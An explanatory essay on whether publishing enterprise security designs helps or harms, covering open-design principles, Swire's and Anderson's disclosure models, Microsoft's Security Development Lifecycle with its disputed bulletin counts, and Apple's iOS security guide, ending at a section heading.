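# Published enterprise security architectures and what happened after their publication

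## Why companies kept their defenses secret, and how to judge what publication did

An enterprise security architecture is a company's plan for protecting its computers, software and data. It covers matters such as who may log in to what, how engineers check code before release, and what happens when a laptop goes missing. Companies long treated these plans as confidential, but between 2004 and 2019 four large American technology companies made parts of theirs public. Microsoft described its process for building software, Apple wrote a guide to the protections inside its products, Google explained the system its employees use to reach internal applications, and Netflix released some of its security tools for free. Since 2024, AI developers have been publishing accounts of their own security, with the added worry that anyone who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up)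 can run the model. A published security design is a company's own public account of how it protects its systems or products, or the code it releases for that purpose.

A security chief who has to approve such a publication hears that intruders will use it to find weak points, but also that outsiders will notice mistakes and send corrections, while other companies copy the good parts. The fear of helping intruders is old, and governments share it. In *Entries Tagged “disclosure”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts how the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret because terrorists might use them as a "virtual road map".

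Companies also had reasons for secrecy besides fear of intruders. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Ross Anderson drew on long experience at Cambridge University of reporting flaws to the makers of security products. Many makers kept quiet about a flaw until television coverage forced them to acknowledge it, and Anderson suspected that they did not want to take back earlier promises of absolute protection. Microsoft managers once argued that releasing source code would lead to many patent lawsuits. When an antitrust settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors, except where sharing might harm security, the company concluded that many more parts of its systems were relevant to security than it had previously thought.

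Secrecy could also backfire. Anderson and two colleagues disclosed flaws in cash machine systems as expert witnesses at a trial, and in February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting them. Because of the threatened order, the three had published a technical report just before the hearing, and readers downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

### What open design asks for

The case against secrecy dates back to the telegraph era. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published a survey of military cryptography that proposed six principles for any cipher system. Petitcolas (2023) gives them in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. The famous second principle is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The third is that the keys must be easy to change. These principles go together because an army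 that loses a key can pick another, but replacing a secret method means inventing a new one and retraining everyone who used the old one. Petitcolas concludes that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few of them and make them easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into computing in 1975 as "open design," one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The passage, reproduced in full in Levchenko's university computer security course *CSE 127* (2017), gives three reasons for the principle. First, if protection rests on keys and passwords alone, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without the review doing damage. Second, a skeptical user can check that the system is good enough for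 the purpose. Third, nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. The third reason is strong for a phone or an operating system, which any attacker can buy and take apart, but much weaker for a system that exists only inside one company.

In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder reported a dissenting view from people used to military security. These people accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but still wanted to hide the design because doing so makes an attack harder and, above all, raises the attacker's risk of getting caught while exploring. This is a reasonable position, and later writers concede much of it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, which draws lessons from computer security for the debate on transparency in AI, grant that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its owner also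 keeps the design secret. In their view, the mistake is to rely mainly on attackers not knowing how a defense works, which is what "security through obscurity" properly refers to.

So neither principle obliges a company to publish anything. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy has the design, and they can do that while keeping it secret. There is even less reason under either principle to publish keys, exact machine configurations, or alarm thresholds, which are the small, replaceable secrets that Kerckhoffs's third principle allows. A company can change an alarm threshold in an afternoon, and if changing it would leave the company defenseless, the design is flawed.

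### Four things a company can publish

Arguments about openness often go wrong because people have different kinds of publications in mind. A company can publish a process its engineers follow, such as threat modeling, where they list the possible attacks on a system, and what would stop them, before anyone builds it. An intruder learns very little from such a document because it describes no particular weakness. Other companies can copy the process immediately, but readers cannot tell from the document whether the publishing company really follows it.

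A description of a product or an internal system gives away more. It shows which defenses exist and how they fit together, and a careful reader can work out which ones are missing. Outsiders can check the description only if they have access to the product or system. Anyone can buy a phone and test it against its maker's guide, but nobody outside a company can test a gateway that serves only its employees.

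When a company publishes source code, outsiders can look for mistakes in it and use the tool themselves. They still don't know whether the company runs the same version or uses sensible settings. To let outsiders verify this, the company has to publish a system they can run and check, along with a way to confirm that the software they examined is the software on the company's own machines. This is by far the most demanding of the four, and it became a serious option for large online services only in the 2020s.

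### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to know why soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships" while programmers say the opposite, that "there is no security through obscurity." In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) told a security mailing list that both clichés are often wrong and offered a model of when each one holds.

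*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft, starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works very well against the first trespasser who comes down the path, but badly against anyone who has seen it or heard about it from a friend. The usefulness of hiding a defense therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each try, and whether they share what they learned.

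Computing scores badly on the first count because each attempt takes so little effort. Swire cites a US military figure of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Suppose a software maker sets traps on eleven of the twelve ways into a program, so that a wrong move freezes the program for good. A hacker with one copy will probably fail, but a hacker with many copies can try each way in until one works, and then post the answer publicly.

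Attackers don't always learn about a defense by encountering it repeatedly. An intruder who falls into a pit discovers it, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without finding out where it points. Swire concluded that firewalls and mass-market software benefit from openness in a way that surveillance does not. This difference is the best argument for withholding alarm thresholds, even when a company publishes much else about its defenses.

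Swire found in interviews with network security experts that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that someone else wrote and get stuck if a step fails. So a short delay between finding a flaw and announcing it can be useful.

Defenders can also change their defenses between attacks, as they do when they change passwords and keys, so that what attackers learned earlier no longer helps them. These changes take work, annoy users who have only just memorized the old password, and sometimes introduce new bugs. A company that can change its defenses quickly has less to lose from describing them, because the description goes out of date, while one that needs three years to replace a gateway should be more careful.

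The finished article sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, names the four resulting cases.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

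According to the same summary, disclosure helps most when many third parties use the system, there is no way to inform only friendly defenders, and no one has the authority to order every user to install a fix. A phone with millions of owners fits that description closely, but a company's internal access system fits it poorly because the company is the only user and can order its staff to fix it, much as an army can. If publishing such a system helps defenders, those defenders are mostly other companies, so the publisher bears the risk while others get much of the benefit.

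The security engineer Adam Shostack quickly found a weakness in the model. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) argued that defenders can hardly estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that a low guess leads to bad decisions, such as assuming that intruders will need weeks. Swire replied in the comments and agreed that the quantity is often hard to estimate. The model is therefore useful for identifying the right questions, but it does not give a security chief a numerical answer.

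### Anderson's symmetry argument

Swire asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from openness. Anderson had already suggested, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), that under certain conditions both gain equally.

The argument uses a result from software reliability theory. Testers find the obvious bugs first and the rare ones slowly, and after a long period of testing, the chance that the next test triggers a failure falls roughly as K/t, where t is the time spent testing and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that closing the system makes each bug take λ times as long to find, for testers and attackers alike. If λ is 5, a bug that took ten minutes to find now takes fifty. For a given set of bugs, an attacker's next attempt is λ times less likely to succeed. But t hours of testing now remove only as many bugs as t/λ hours did before, so more bugs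 remain. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate is K/t again.

Anderson said that this requires enough bugs for statistics to work. The bugs must be independent of each other, people must find them at random, and the owner must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. Real systems violate all of these conditions, and Anderson wanted to draw attention to the violations because any advantage of openness or secrecy has to come from them.

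By one count that Anderson cites, IBM repaired bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. When a vendor is that slow to fix flaws, openness helps attackers immediately but defenders only much later. The need for hostile evaluation, however, favors openness, because rivals and ambitious research students are often much better at finding flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor.

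The independence assumption also fails. Banks protect cash machine customers' PINs with special cryptographic processors. These had existed for some twenty years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks followed quickly and left the technology largely ineffective. One can read this as a warning about obscurity, because the flaws went uncorrected all that time, though a banker might answer that twenty years without published attacks is a reasonable result.

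Anderson also gives a reason to doubt that outside readers alone can ever give defenders the advantage. In his example, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one after about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours still has roughly one chance in a thousand of having found that same bug. Corrections from outsiders help against such an attacker only if they remove whole classes of flaws at a time.

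### A formula for the trade-off

A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on small changes. Suppose that intruders make n independent attempts on a company and that each succeeds with probability p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a company faces 50 break-in attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one break-in is 64%. If publishing the design makes intruders slightly better informed and raises their success rate to 3%, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 78%. If readers' corrections lower the success rate to 1%, the chance of a break-in falls to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, not taken from any company's records. They show that a change of one percentage point per attempt, far too small to notice in a year of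 incident reports, can determine whether publishing was a good decision.

Timing also matters, because intruders can use a publication on the day it appears, while corrections take time. If 10 of the 50 attempts come before the fixes, each with a 3% chance of success, and 40 come after, each with a 1% chance, the total risk is about 51%, which is still better than with silence. If 30 come before the fixes, the total risk is 67%, which is worse than with silence. Publication may also attract more attempts. A hundred attempts at 1% each carry a total risk of 63%, in which case the corrections have gained the company almost nothing.

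At 500 attempts, even the corrected system has a more than 99% chance of being breached, and p has to drop to about 0.1% before the risk returns to around 40%. These figures illustrate Swire's point about easily repeated attacks, since secrecy and modest repairs do little against enough attempts.

The assumption that attempts are independent is weak. Intruders learn as they go, so p tends to rise from one attempt to the next, and fifty tries with the same stolen password should count as one attempt.

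### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe p directly, so judging a publication's effects means looking at three kinds of events: attacks on the publisher, changes in what governments and the rest of the industry do, and outside scrutiny, meaning examination of the design by people who do not work for its owner, whether or not the owner invited them.

The timing of an attack proves almost nothing about whether publication helped the intruders, because they would attack companies of this size anyway. Better evidence would be a targeted attack on a company that had published its design, with some sign that the intruders used the publication. That sign might be a copy among their files, testimony in court, or a route through the defenses that only a reader of the document would have known to try. Evidence that publication didn't help is easier to find. If the intruders got in through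 a supplier, or through an old server that the published design never covered, the publication probably helped them little.

Good evidence that a company's document had influence includes a standard that cites it, a drafter who names it as a source, or other companies running the released code. Resemblance alone is not good evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list already included least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions it needs. A government rulebook that requires least privilege today may therefore not have drawn on a company that recommended it forty years after that list.

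Scrutiny is the easiest effect of publication to trace, because a researcher starts from the published design and reports a flaw, and the company then changes something. Counts of reported flaws are harder to interpret, because they can rise when the product gets worse or when a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) starts paying more. The possibility of scrutiny means little by itself. Hall and colleagues repeat Schneier's caution that open code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws those people find.

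Even with these tests, harm from publication will look rarer in the surviving record than it is, by an amount that nobody can estimate. Intruders seldom explain where they got their information, and victims may not know that there was an intrusion. Dave Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, objected to Swire's comparisons with the physical world because a person can tell whether somebody stole a chair today, but not so easily whether somebody broke into the computer.

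Differences in which companies publish skew the evidence in the same direction. A company with a weak design has every reason to keep it secret, so published designs come disproportionately from firms with money, skilled staff and confidence in their work. If these firms later suffer few break-ins, their staff may be the reason. Companies also have motives other than security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) extended the earlier model from what is best for everyone to what a system's owner has reason to do. The Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the paper describes two largely separate calculations, one about security and the other about competition. A company may publish to sell a product or to get its own method adopted as the standard, and may leave out whatever would help a rival, so publication is poor evidence that the company judged openness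 to be safe.

The hardest problem is that no one can observe the same company, in the same years, with its design unpublished. For software, Anderson suggested the nearest thing to an experiment, which is to find code that has split into an open and a closed version and track how the reliability of each grows. This method can't be used on companies because they don't split into published and unpublished versions.

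## Microsoft publishes its secure development process, 2002–2012

Microsoft was the first of the four companies to publish, after several years of security problems. In 2001 two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anyone's help), Code Red and Nimda, spread through its web server software, Internet Information Services (IIS). In a collection of staff memories Microsoft posted twenty years later, the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that some customers began to reconsider using IIS. So many people called about security incidents in those years that the company bused engineers to its support center, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*.

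In December 2001 Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a new book by Howard and David LeBlanc. Gates had read it by the following Monday. In January 2002 he sent every employee a memo that launched the Trustworthy Computing program and asked for software as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. He wrote that people hold confidential phone conversations without worrying about leaks, but that computing "falls well short of this."

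Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security assurance, said in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the team behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for software developers, had already stopped before shipping and worked only on security until it was satisfied. But .NET had a few hundred developers, while one manager called Windows a "9,000-person supertanker", and stopping Windows development at first seemed ridiculous. In early February 2002 the whole Windows division stopped anyway, for what Microsoft called a "security push". Other teams held their own, and an eight-week review of the Exchange 2000 mail server found outright flaws and insecure permissions and default settings, according to Redmond Magazine's *Exchange 2000 SP3 Posted* (2002).

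Worms continued to hit Microsoft products after the security pushes. In 2003, Slammer hit SQL Server and Blaster hit Windows. In the 2010 slide presentation *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner calls the pushes a fairly quick way to improve, but immature and ad hoc, and says the continuing attacks showed the need for something permanent. Microsoft launched that permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), in July 2004.

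### One feature on its way through the process

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) described the new process, known as the SDL, to people outside Microsoft. Lipner and Howard had presented a first version at a conference in Tucson in December 2004. The SDL was becoming mandatory for any Microsoft software that handled personal data, ran inside organizations or connected to a network, which covered almost everything except games for small children.

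Suppose a team working on a server operating system wants to add a service that receives scanned documents from office copiers over the network. Before designing anything, the team asks the company's central security group for an advisor, whom Microsoft staff called a "security buddy". The advisor reviews the team's plans, tells it which security milestones it must meet, and stays until release. The team had planned to accept scans from any machine because passwords are a nuisance to set up on a copier, but the advisor asks it to reconsider.

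In the design phase the team draws up a threat model, which lists what needs protection (the stored scans and the server) and how an attacker could reach it (through the network connection or the contents of a scan). An attacker could read a contract the legal department scanned, fill the disk with junk, or send a malformed image that makes the service run the attacker's commands. For each threat the team estimates the risk and chooses a countermeasure. Copiers will have to log in, each will have a storage limit, and the service will run with few permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it gains little.

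The team also reduces the "attack surface", the parts of the software that an attacker can reach. Howard's table in *How Do They Do It?*, a November 2005 article for programmers, shows that code that is off by default exposes less than code that is on, and a service open only to the local network exposes less than one open to the whole internet. So the scanning service ships switched off, and a customer who turns it on can reach it only from inside the building. Microsoft's later public guidance recommended turning a feature off by default if fewer than roughly 80% of a program's users use it.

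The programmers then write the code, following rules that forbid certain unsafe practices. C programs store incoming text in a fixed-size block of memory called a buffer, and an old function named strcpy copies text into a buffer without checking that it fits. An attacker who sends too much text can overwrite neighboring memory and sometimes take control of the program. Microsoft banned strcpy from new code, so the programmers use a replacement that requires the buffer's size. A static analysis tool, which examines source code without running it, then checks for similar mistakes. Microsoft's own tools were PREfix and PREfast. In the scanning service, PREfast finds a place where a programmer gave the wrong buffer size.

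Testers also "fuzz" the service by damaging valid scans in many ways, feeding them in and watching for crashes. They might swap random bytes, turn a positive number negative or remove the marker at the end of a piece of text. One damaged scan has a width of minus one pixel, so the service reserves too little memory and crashes. Fuzzing needs separate setup for each file format and network protocol, which is partly why it often catches errors that static analysis misses.

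Once the feature works and has gone out to beta testers, the team holds its security push, in which it updates the threat model, reviews code and tests again. The team assigns each code file a named person and a priority, and the push cannot end until reviewers have finished the top-priority code. Windows Server 2003 had its push this late only because it was nearly complete when Gates wrote the memo, but Microsoft decided that the timing was good because reviewers see the finished product, including old code that nobody changed. This timing helps with the scanning service, where reviewers discover that it decodes images with a library that another team wrote ten years earlier and that nobody has ever fuzzed.

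Two to six months before the software is complete, the central security group conducts the Final Security Review. The team fills in a questionnaire, and Howard's article includes some of the questions, such as which protocols the team fuzzed, whether the component accepts connections without a login, and why any of its code runs with full system privileges. The reviewers also recheck bugs that the team chose not to fix. Among them is an entry labeled "rare crash on very large scans", and the reviewers realize that an attacker could use it to take over the server. If they find a pattern of such flaws, the team has to return to the earlier phase that should have caught them. The review does not try to find every remaining flaw, which Lipner and Howard considered infeasible.

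After release, an outside researcher reports a flaw in the way the service makes thumbnails. Microsoft's engineers reproduce it and search the surrounding code for similar mistakes, which Hensing, in *Behind The Scenes*, calls "variation hunting". Once they have a fix, they write a post-mortem on which tests or tools could have found the flaw. Microsoft uses these findings when it revises the SDL, which it did every six months at first.

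*Microsoft Security Fundamentals* (2006), a talk by Microsoft's Andrew Cushman at the Black Hat hacker conference, describes the emergency response to a flaw in a Windows image format that became public on December 27, 2005. Microsoft released a fix nine days later, after testers had run more than 450,000 test cases and tried the fix with over 400 applications.

Microsoft's security group considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the process, and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, a poor way to find bugs. If a late penetration test found many flaws, the earlier work had failed. Lipner and Howard acknowledged that these rankings rested on the group's opinions and anecdotes, not on measurements.

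### How many bulletins?

Lipner and Howard used counts of security bulletins, the notices that Microsoft issues with its fixes, as evidence that the process worked. Jeremy Epstein, who heard Lipner speak in Tucson, wrote in *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference* (2004) that Microsoft graded itself on flaws that outsiders reported because it could not control those reports, and so could not fudge the numbers.

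Their main comparison was between Windows 2000, built without the new methods, and Windows Server 2003, built with most of them, in the first year after each release. Several similar counts exist. Gates showed an audience one covering the first 300 days, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Microsoft Says Security Improvements Coming* (2004). Soon afterwards he sent customers another covering 320 days, which Microsoft also published on a staff blog. Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, counted the bulletins again and found a much smaller improvement, as Rossi (2004) reported in *Windows Server 2003 security questioned*. When the SDL paper came out, Naraine (2005) gave a fourth pair of numbers in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* but did not state the period they covered.

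| Who counted, and over what period | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, first 300 days | 36 | 6 | 83% | Enterprise Systems Journal |
| Gates, first 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, period not stated | 62 | 24 | 61% | Naraine |
| Wilcox, about the first 320 days | 28 | 15 | 46% | Rossi |

Wilcox suspected that a change in Microsoft's severity ratings had exaggerated the difference. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the old Windows 2000 bulletins on the new scale. But re-rating only moves bulletins between categories, so it explains why Microsoft found 40 and Wilcox found 28 only if Wilcox had left out bulletins that originally had a low rating.

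The third row is also odd. If it covers the first year, Microsoft had issued 9 serious bulletins for Windows Server 2003 by day 320 and 24 by day 365, which means 15 in six and a half weeks. The row more likely covers a longer period or counts individual flaws, since one bulletin can cover several. All four counts fell, but the size of the fall depends heavily on who was counting.

Microsoft's totals for all products suggest that the SDL was not the only cause. The company issued a record 100 bulletins in 2000 and 60 in 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), and that drop came before the Gates memo. The total rose to 72 in 2002, then fell to 51 and 45 in the next two years. Windows 2000 spent its first year on the market in that record year, so almost any successor would have looked better by comparison.

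### The same product before and after

Lipner and Howard also counted bulletins for SQL Server and Exchange before and after each team put the results of a security push into a service pack, a bundle of fixes for an existing product. They used equal periods before and after, 24 months for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange. Hensing reports 16 bulletins for SQL Server 2000 in the 24 months before its service pack and 3 in the 27 months after. For Exchange 2000, Microsoft reported 7 bulletins on its blog for the 21 months before and 1 for the 21 months after.

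These falls look dramatic, but software that people keep testing and repairing yields fewer new flaws each year even if nobody holds a security push. Anderson's K/t rule gives a rough idea of how many fewer. Under that rule, the number of flaws that people find between testing times a and b is

K × ln(b/a)

If SQL Server 2000 had received the equivalent of one month of outside testing by its release, its first 24 months on the market would take t from 1 to 25, and the next 27 months would take it from 25 to 52. Since ln(25) is about 3.2 and ln(52/25) is about 0.73, the second period should produce only 23% as many flaws as the first. The count would fall from 16 to about 4 without a security push, and the actual count was 3. If the product had already received a year's worth of testing by its release, the same calculation gives a fall to about 8, and the push would explain a good deal of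 the decline.

Nobody knows which starting value is right, so the SQL Server numbers alone are weak evidence. But Slammer struck SQL Server in January 2003, at about the time of the service pack, and must have drawn more bug hunters to the product. Three bulletins in the following two years is therefore a better result for Microsoft than the formula implies.

IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, is the most persuasive case. In two years Microsoft issued only one bulletin for it, for a component that customers had to install separately. After Code Red and Nimda, many people had reason to look for holes in IIS. But the IIS team was also unusually motivated and might have done well with any sensible method. Cushman, who ran its engineering, had rejected a change to a default setting in IIS 5. He later took responsibility at Black Hat for Code Red and Nimda, and hired an outside firm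 to attack the new version.

### Who grades the company

Epstein's note about fudging is only half right. Outsiders decide when to report a flaw, but Microsoft decides whether the flaw gets its own bulletin, shares one with others, or is fixed in an update without being disclosed. A critic writing as security curmudgeon (2004), in *Re: Security a Work in Progress for Microsoft*, charged that the company had long fixed serious flaws silently and that its counts therefore meant "absolutely nothing". That goes too far, because silent fixes could produce the decline only if they had become more common after 2002. The critic offered no evidence that they had, though nobody outside Microsoft could rule it out.

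Lipner and Howard also had no control group. They did not compare Windows with a competitor's server software over the same years, which would have shown whether flaws were getting rarer everywhere or whether researchers had turned to other targets. All the data came from Microsoft, the company whose work they were assessing. They acknowledged that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, but a few pages later they concluded that Microsoft's experience showed the SDL to be effective. By November 2005, Howard was answering the question of whether the SDL worked with "a resounding Yes!", citing 50 to 60% fewer security defects.

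The numbers in the 2005 paper also reflect only the security pushes and some early parts of the process, because none of the products it covered had gone through the complete SDL. According to Microsoft (2005), the first products to do so, including Visual Studio 2005 and SQL Server 2005, came out that November. A company that copied the whole SDL in the spring of 2005 was relying on Microsoft's judgment that the rest of the process would help too.

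Better evidence came later from the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who fuzzed several generations of Microsoft Office. He found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 but only 7 potential ones in Office 2010, according to Lipner's account in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Because someone who did not work on Office tested both old and new versions, the result did not depend on how Microsoft wrote its bulletins. It is still narrow, because Microsoft's own testers had been fuzzing Office for years and had presumably removed the kind of bugs that fuzzing finds.

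Microsoft itself later put less weight on its first measure. Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), an excerpt from a Network World interview with Lipner, is headlined "Don't judge Microsoft security by the number of Patch Tuesday bulletins". In the interview, Lipner said the SDL's biggest benefit was fewer exploitable flaws, which he credited partly to a smaller attack surface that makes the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

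### From a short paper to a free manual

The 2005 paper ran to 19 pages. Howard announced it on Bugtraq, a public mailing list about software flaws, in *Security Development Lifecycle Whitepaper Available* (2005), so some of its first readers were people who broke Microsoft's products as a hobby or for a living. The paper explained the phases but gave few of the detailed rules. Howard's magazine article that November added the list of banned functions and the review questions. Microsoft also put PREfast and other internal tools into Visual Studio 2005, which many outside developers used to write Windows software.

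In mid-2006 Howard and Lipner published a book on the SDL, which a Datamation columnist recommended to everyone who develops software. It came with a disk, and Microsoft told programmers that one file on it would help them find banned functions in their own code. Readers could therefore apply one of Microsoft's rules right away, as well as read about it.

Microsoft first publicly released its detailed guidance on the SDL process in 2007 or 2008; the company's retrospectives differ on the year. Microsoft described the 78-page document as the first general online release of the details, and said it published them to be transparent about how it developed its products. By 2010 it also offered a "Simplified SDL" for organizations of any size and for platforms other than Windows, along with free tools for threat modeling, basic fuzzing, and checking that a finished program had the required protections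 turned on.

The 2012 edition of the guidance carries a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and adapt the text for noncommercial purposes if they credit Microsoft and share their version on the same terms. Microsoft removed references to internal resources and warned readers not to assume that it followed the documented process exactly on every product. It also did not publish the metrics executives used to see how well each team was complying.

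In 2005, Lipner told eWeek about one motive for all this sharing. As Microsoft's own products improved, he said, attackers would turn to other companies' applications, websites and corporate customers, and "We want the rest of the industry to be ready when those attacks happen". The sharing was generous, and it also helped Microsoft's business. Customers whose Windows computers are compromised through another company's program may well blame Windows. The tools also gave developers another reason to buy Visual Studio.

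### Copies and look-alikes

In 2010 Lipner asked on a slide, "Who Uses the SDL?", and answered that Microsoft didn't know. People could download the tools without registering. Some large organizations had worked with Microsoft on adapting the process, mostly without saying so in public, and some users, large and small, had told the company that they followed it. Those organizations are the best evidence from these years that others copied the process, but hardly any of them are publicly identified.

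Publication could also help people who never adopted the SDL itself. In *Microsoft Security Lifecycle*, Shostack pointed out that a security engineer elsewhere could now tell reluctant managers either that their company should emulate Microsoft or that "Even Microsoft does" this. The second argument worked because of Microsoft's bad reputation. A manager would struggle to dismiss threat modeling as a luxury when it was practiced by the company whose software Code Red had attacked.

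Other developments of the period are harder to attribute to Microsoft. In 2007 Microsoft and four other technology companies founded SAFECode, an association for sharing secure development practices. Several companies wrote its guides together, so the guides reflect more than Microsoft's practices. Adobe's Secure Product Lifecycle had phases much like Microsoft's, but both companies made widely attacked software and may have reached similar conclusions independently. The BSIMM surveys, which began in 2009 with nine companies including Microsoft and Adobe, recorded how common practices such as code review and threat modeling had become, but not where companies had learned them.

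ISO/IEC 27034, an international standard on application security whose first part appeared in 2011, includes an annex that uses the SDL as its worked example of how an existing process can meet the standard. That counts as influence by the test of citation, although serving as an example is a lesser influence than supplying the rules.

Resemblance is especially weak evidence here because so little in the SDL was new. Least privilege was thirty years old, and Lipner acknowledged in Tucson that academic research on static analysis had shaped the process. In 2010 he promoted the SDL to skeptics by saying that it rested on generally accepted practices and was not only for Windows. Microsoft's contribution was to arrange known practices in sequence, make them compulsory for thousands of engineers, and describe the result in enough detail for others to try it.

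### Reading the SDL as an intruder

The documents do contain a few hints for an attacker. According to the 2012 guidance, the current rules applied only to the new features in a service pack, and the team did not have to change its compiler, the program that turns source code into software and can add protections to it. A product could also ship under rules up to a year old. A careful reader would conclude that the place to look for flaws was old code inside new releases, such as the ten-year-old image library in the scanning service. Lipner and Howard also admitted that static analysis misses some errors and that fuzzing runs for a limited time, so a patient attacker could fuzz for longer.

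An attacker would have looked in the same places without reading the SDL documents. A bug hunter with a copy of Windows could see which protections the compiler had added, and could fuzz any file format without knowing Microsoft's schedule. The documents name no unfixed flaw and describe no defense of Microsoft's own network, so they belong with open source in Swire's table.

The objections that Lipner answered in 2010 fit this reading. Critics said that the SDL suited only Windows, only boxed software or only companies with Microsoft's resources, but none of them complained that it helped intruders. This is far from proof that no intruder ever used it, because someone who used the guidance to find a hole in old code would leave the same traces as someone who found it by luck.

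## Apple documents the iPhone's security, 2012–2019

Apple had said very little in public about its defenses before May 2012, when it posted a document of about 20 pages on the part of its website meant for business customers. *iOS Security* (2012) explains how the iPhone and iPad, which both ran the iOS operating system, protect the data on them. According to AppleInsider's *Apple details iOS security with new guide*, a news site reported on the document after somebody discovered it there, so Apple seems not to have announced it.

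The release surprised people who followed the company. Threatpost's *Apple Details iOS Security Features in New Guide* called it unprecedented. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Taking a bite of the iOS security Apple*, Paul Henry, an analyst at the security company Lumension, complained that Apple had traditionally relied on "security by obscurity". He hoped the guide was the start of something larger.

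Charlie Miller, who had recently co-written a handbook on hacking iOS, thought the release was important but told Threatpost that "There isn't anything really new in that doc". Outsiders had already worked out most of it by reverse engineering the finished product. Apple told nobody when it began shuffling the positions of programs in memory to make them unpredictable to attackers, but researchers noticed. Miller suspected that Apple mainly wanted acceptance from large companies. When SC Media asked whether Apple was now opening up, he said similar hopes had proved wrong several times before.

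Apple's secrecy had mostly kept the iPhone's security design from customers who needed to evaluate it. Skilled attackers could work out the design for themselves, but a hospital's IT department deciding whether doctors could read patient records on an iPhone could not. With the guide, the department could answer many of its questions in an afternoon, while attackers learned little from it.

### A thief with a locked phone

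The guide begins with how the phone starts up. At the factory, Apple writes a small program called the Boot ROM into the processor, where nobody can change it. It contains Apple's public key, a number used to check digital signatures that only Apple can make with its matching private key. The Boot ROM checks Apple's signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone stops and has to be connected to a computer and restored.

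An attacker who cannot forge Apple's signature might still install an old version of iOS that Apple signed and that has a known security hole. To prevent this, the phone contacts Apple's server during each installation and sends its processor's identification number, a random number and fingerprints of the software. The server signs the combination only if Apple still permits that version. Because the signature covers the identification number and the random number, nobody can copy the approval to another phone or reuse it later.

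Apps must also be signed with a certificate that Apple issues after verifying the developer's identity. iOS confines each running app to a "sandbox", where the app can use its own files but not those of other apps.

The guide covers encryption in the most detail. Suppose a thief steals a locked phone, removes the memory chip and tries to read it on a computer. The phone has encrypted each file with a separate key, and has encrypted that key with a "class key" shared by files that need the same level of protection. For the better-protected classes, unlocking the class key takes both the owner's passcode and a secret number fused into the processor at the factory. Software can have the processor encrypt data with this number but cannot read the number itself, and Apple says it keeps no record of it. The thief therefore cannot decrypt these files from the memory chip alone and has to guess passcodes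 on the phone itself.

Apple made each guess slow on purpose, at about 80 milliseconds. A passcode of six lowercase letters and digits has 36^6 possible values, so trying them all takes

36^6 × 0.08 seconds ≈ 5.5 years

The lock screen adds longer and longer delays after wrong guesses, and owners can set the phone to erase itself after ten.

The guide also disclosed weaknesses that a thief could use. In 2012, any file that an app's developer had not assigned to a stronger protection class went into one called "No Protection", whose key the phone could use without the passcode. The guide acknowledged that encrypting such a file only allowed it to be erased quickly from a distance. It also warned that attackers could guess a backup's password on many computers at once, because the backup did not depend on the phone's secret number. This gave thieves a reason to look for backups on the owner's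 laptop.

Apple later closed the first of these gaps. According to Apple's *iOS Security* (2014), third-party apps installed on iOS 7 or later received protection automatically. It is unknown whether criticism of the published guide influenced that change.

### From 20 pages to 300

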